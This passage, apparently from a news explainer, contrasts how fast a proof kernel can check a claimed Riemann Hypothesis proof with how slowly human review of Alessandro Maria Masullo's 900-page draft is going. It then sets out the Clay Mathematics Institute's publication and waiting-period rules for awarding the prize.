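Checking a proof by reading it is much slower than running a kernel, as a rival proof shows. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it when Understanding AI described it in late November. They may learn more from reading it than from running a kernel, but they can't determine in a day whether it is right.

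The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved on its website on 22 November. Its rules, as unwire.hk summarizes them, require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The rules make no exception for a proof that a kernel has accepted. Even if a journal had published a full account in December 2026, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before December 2028.
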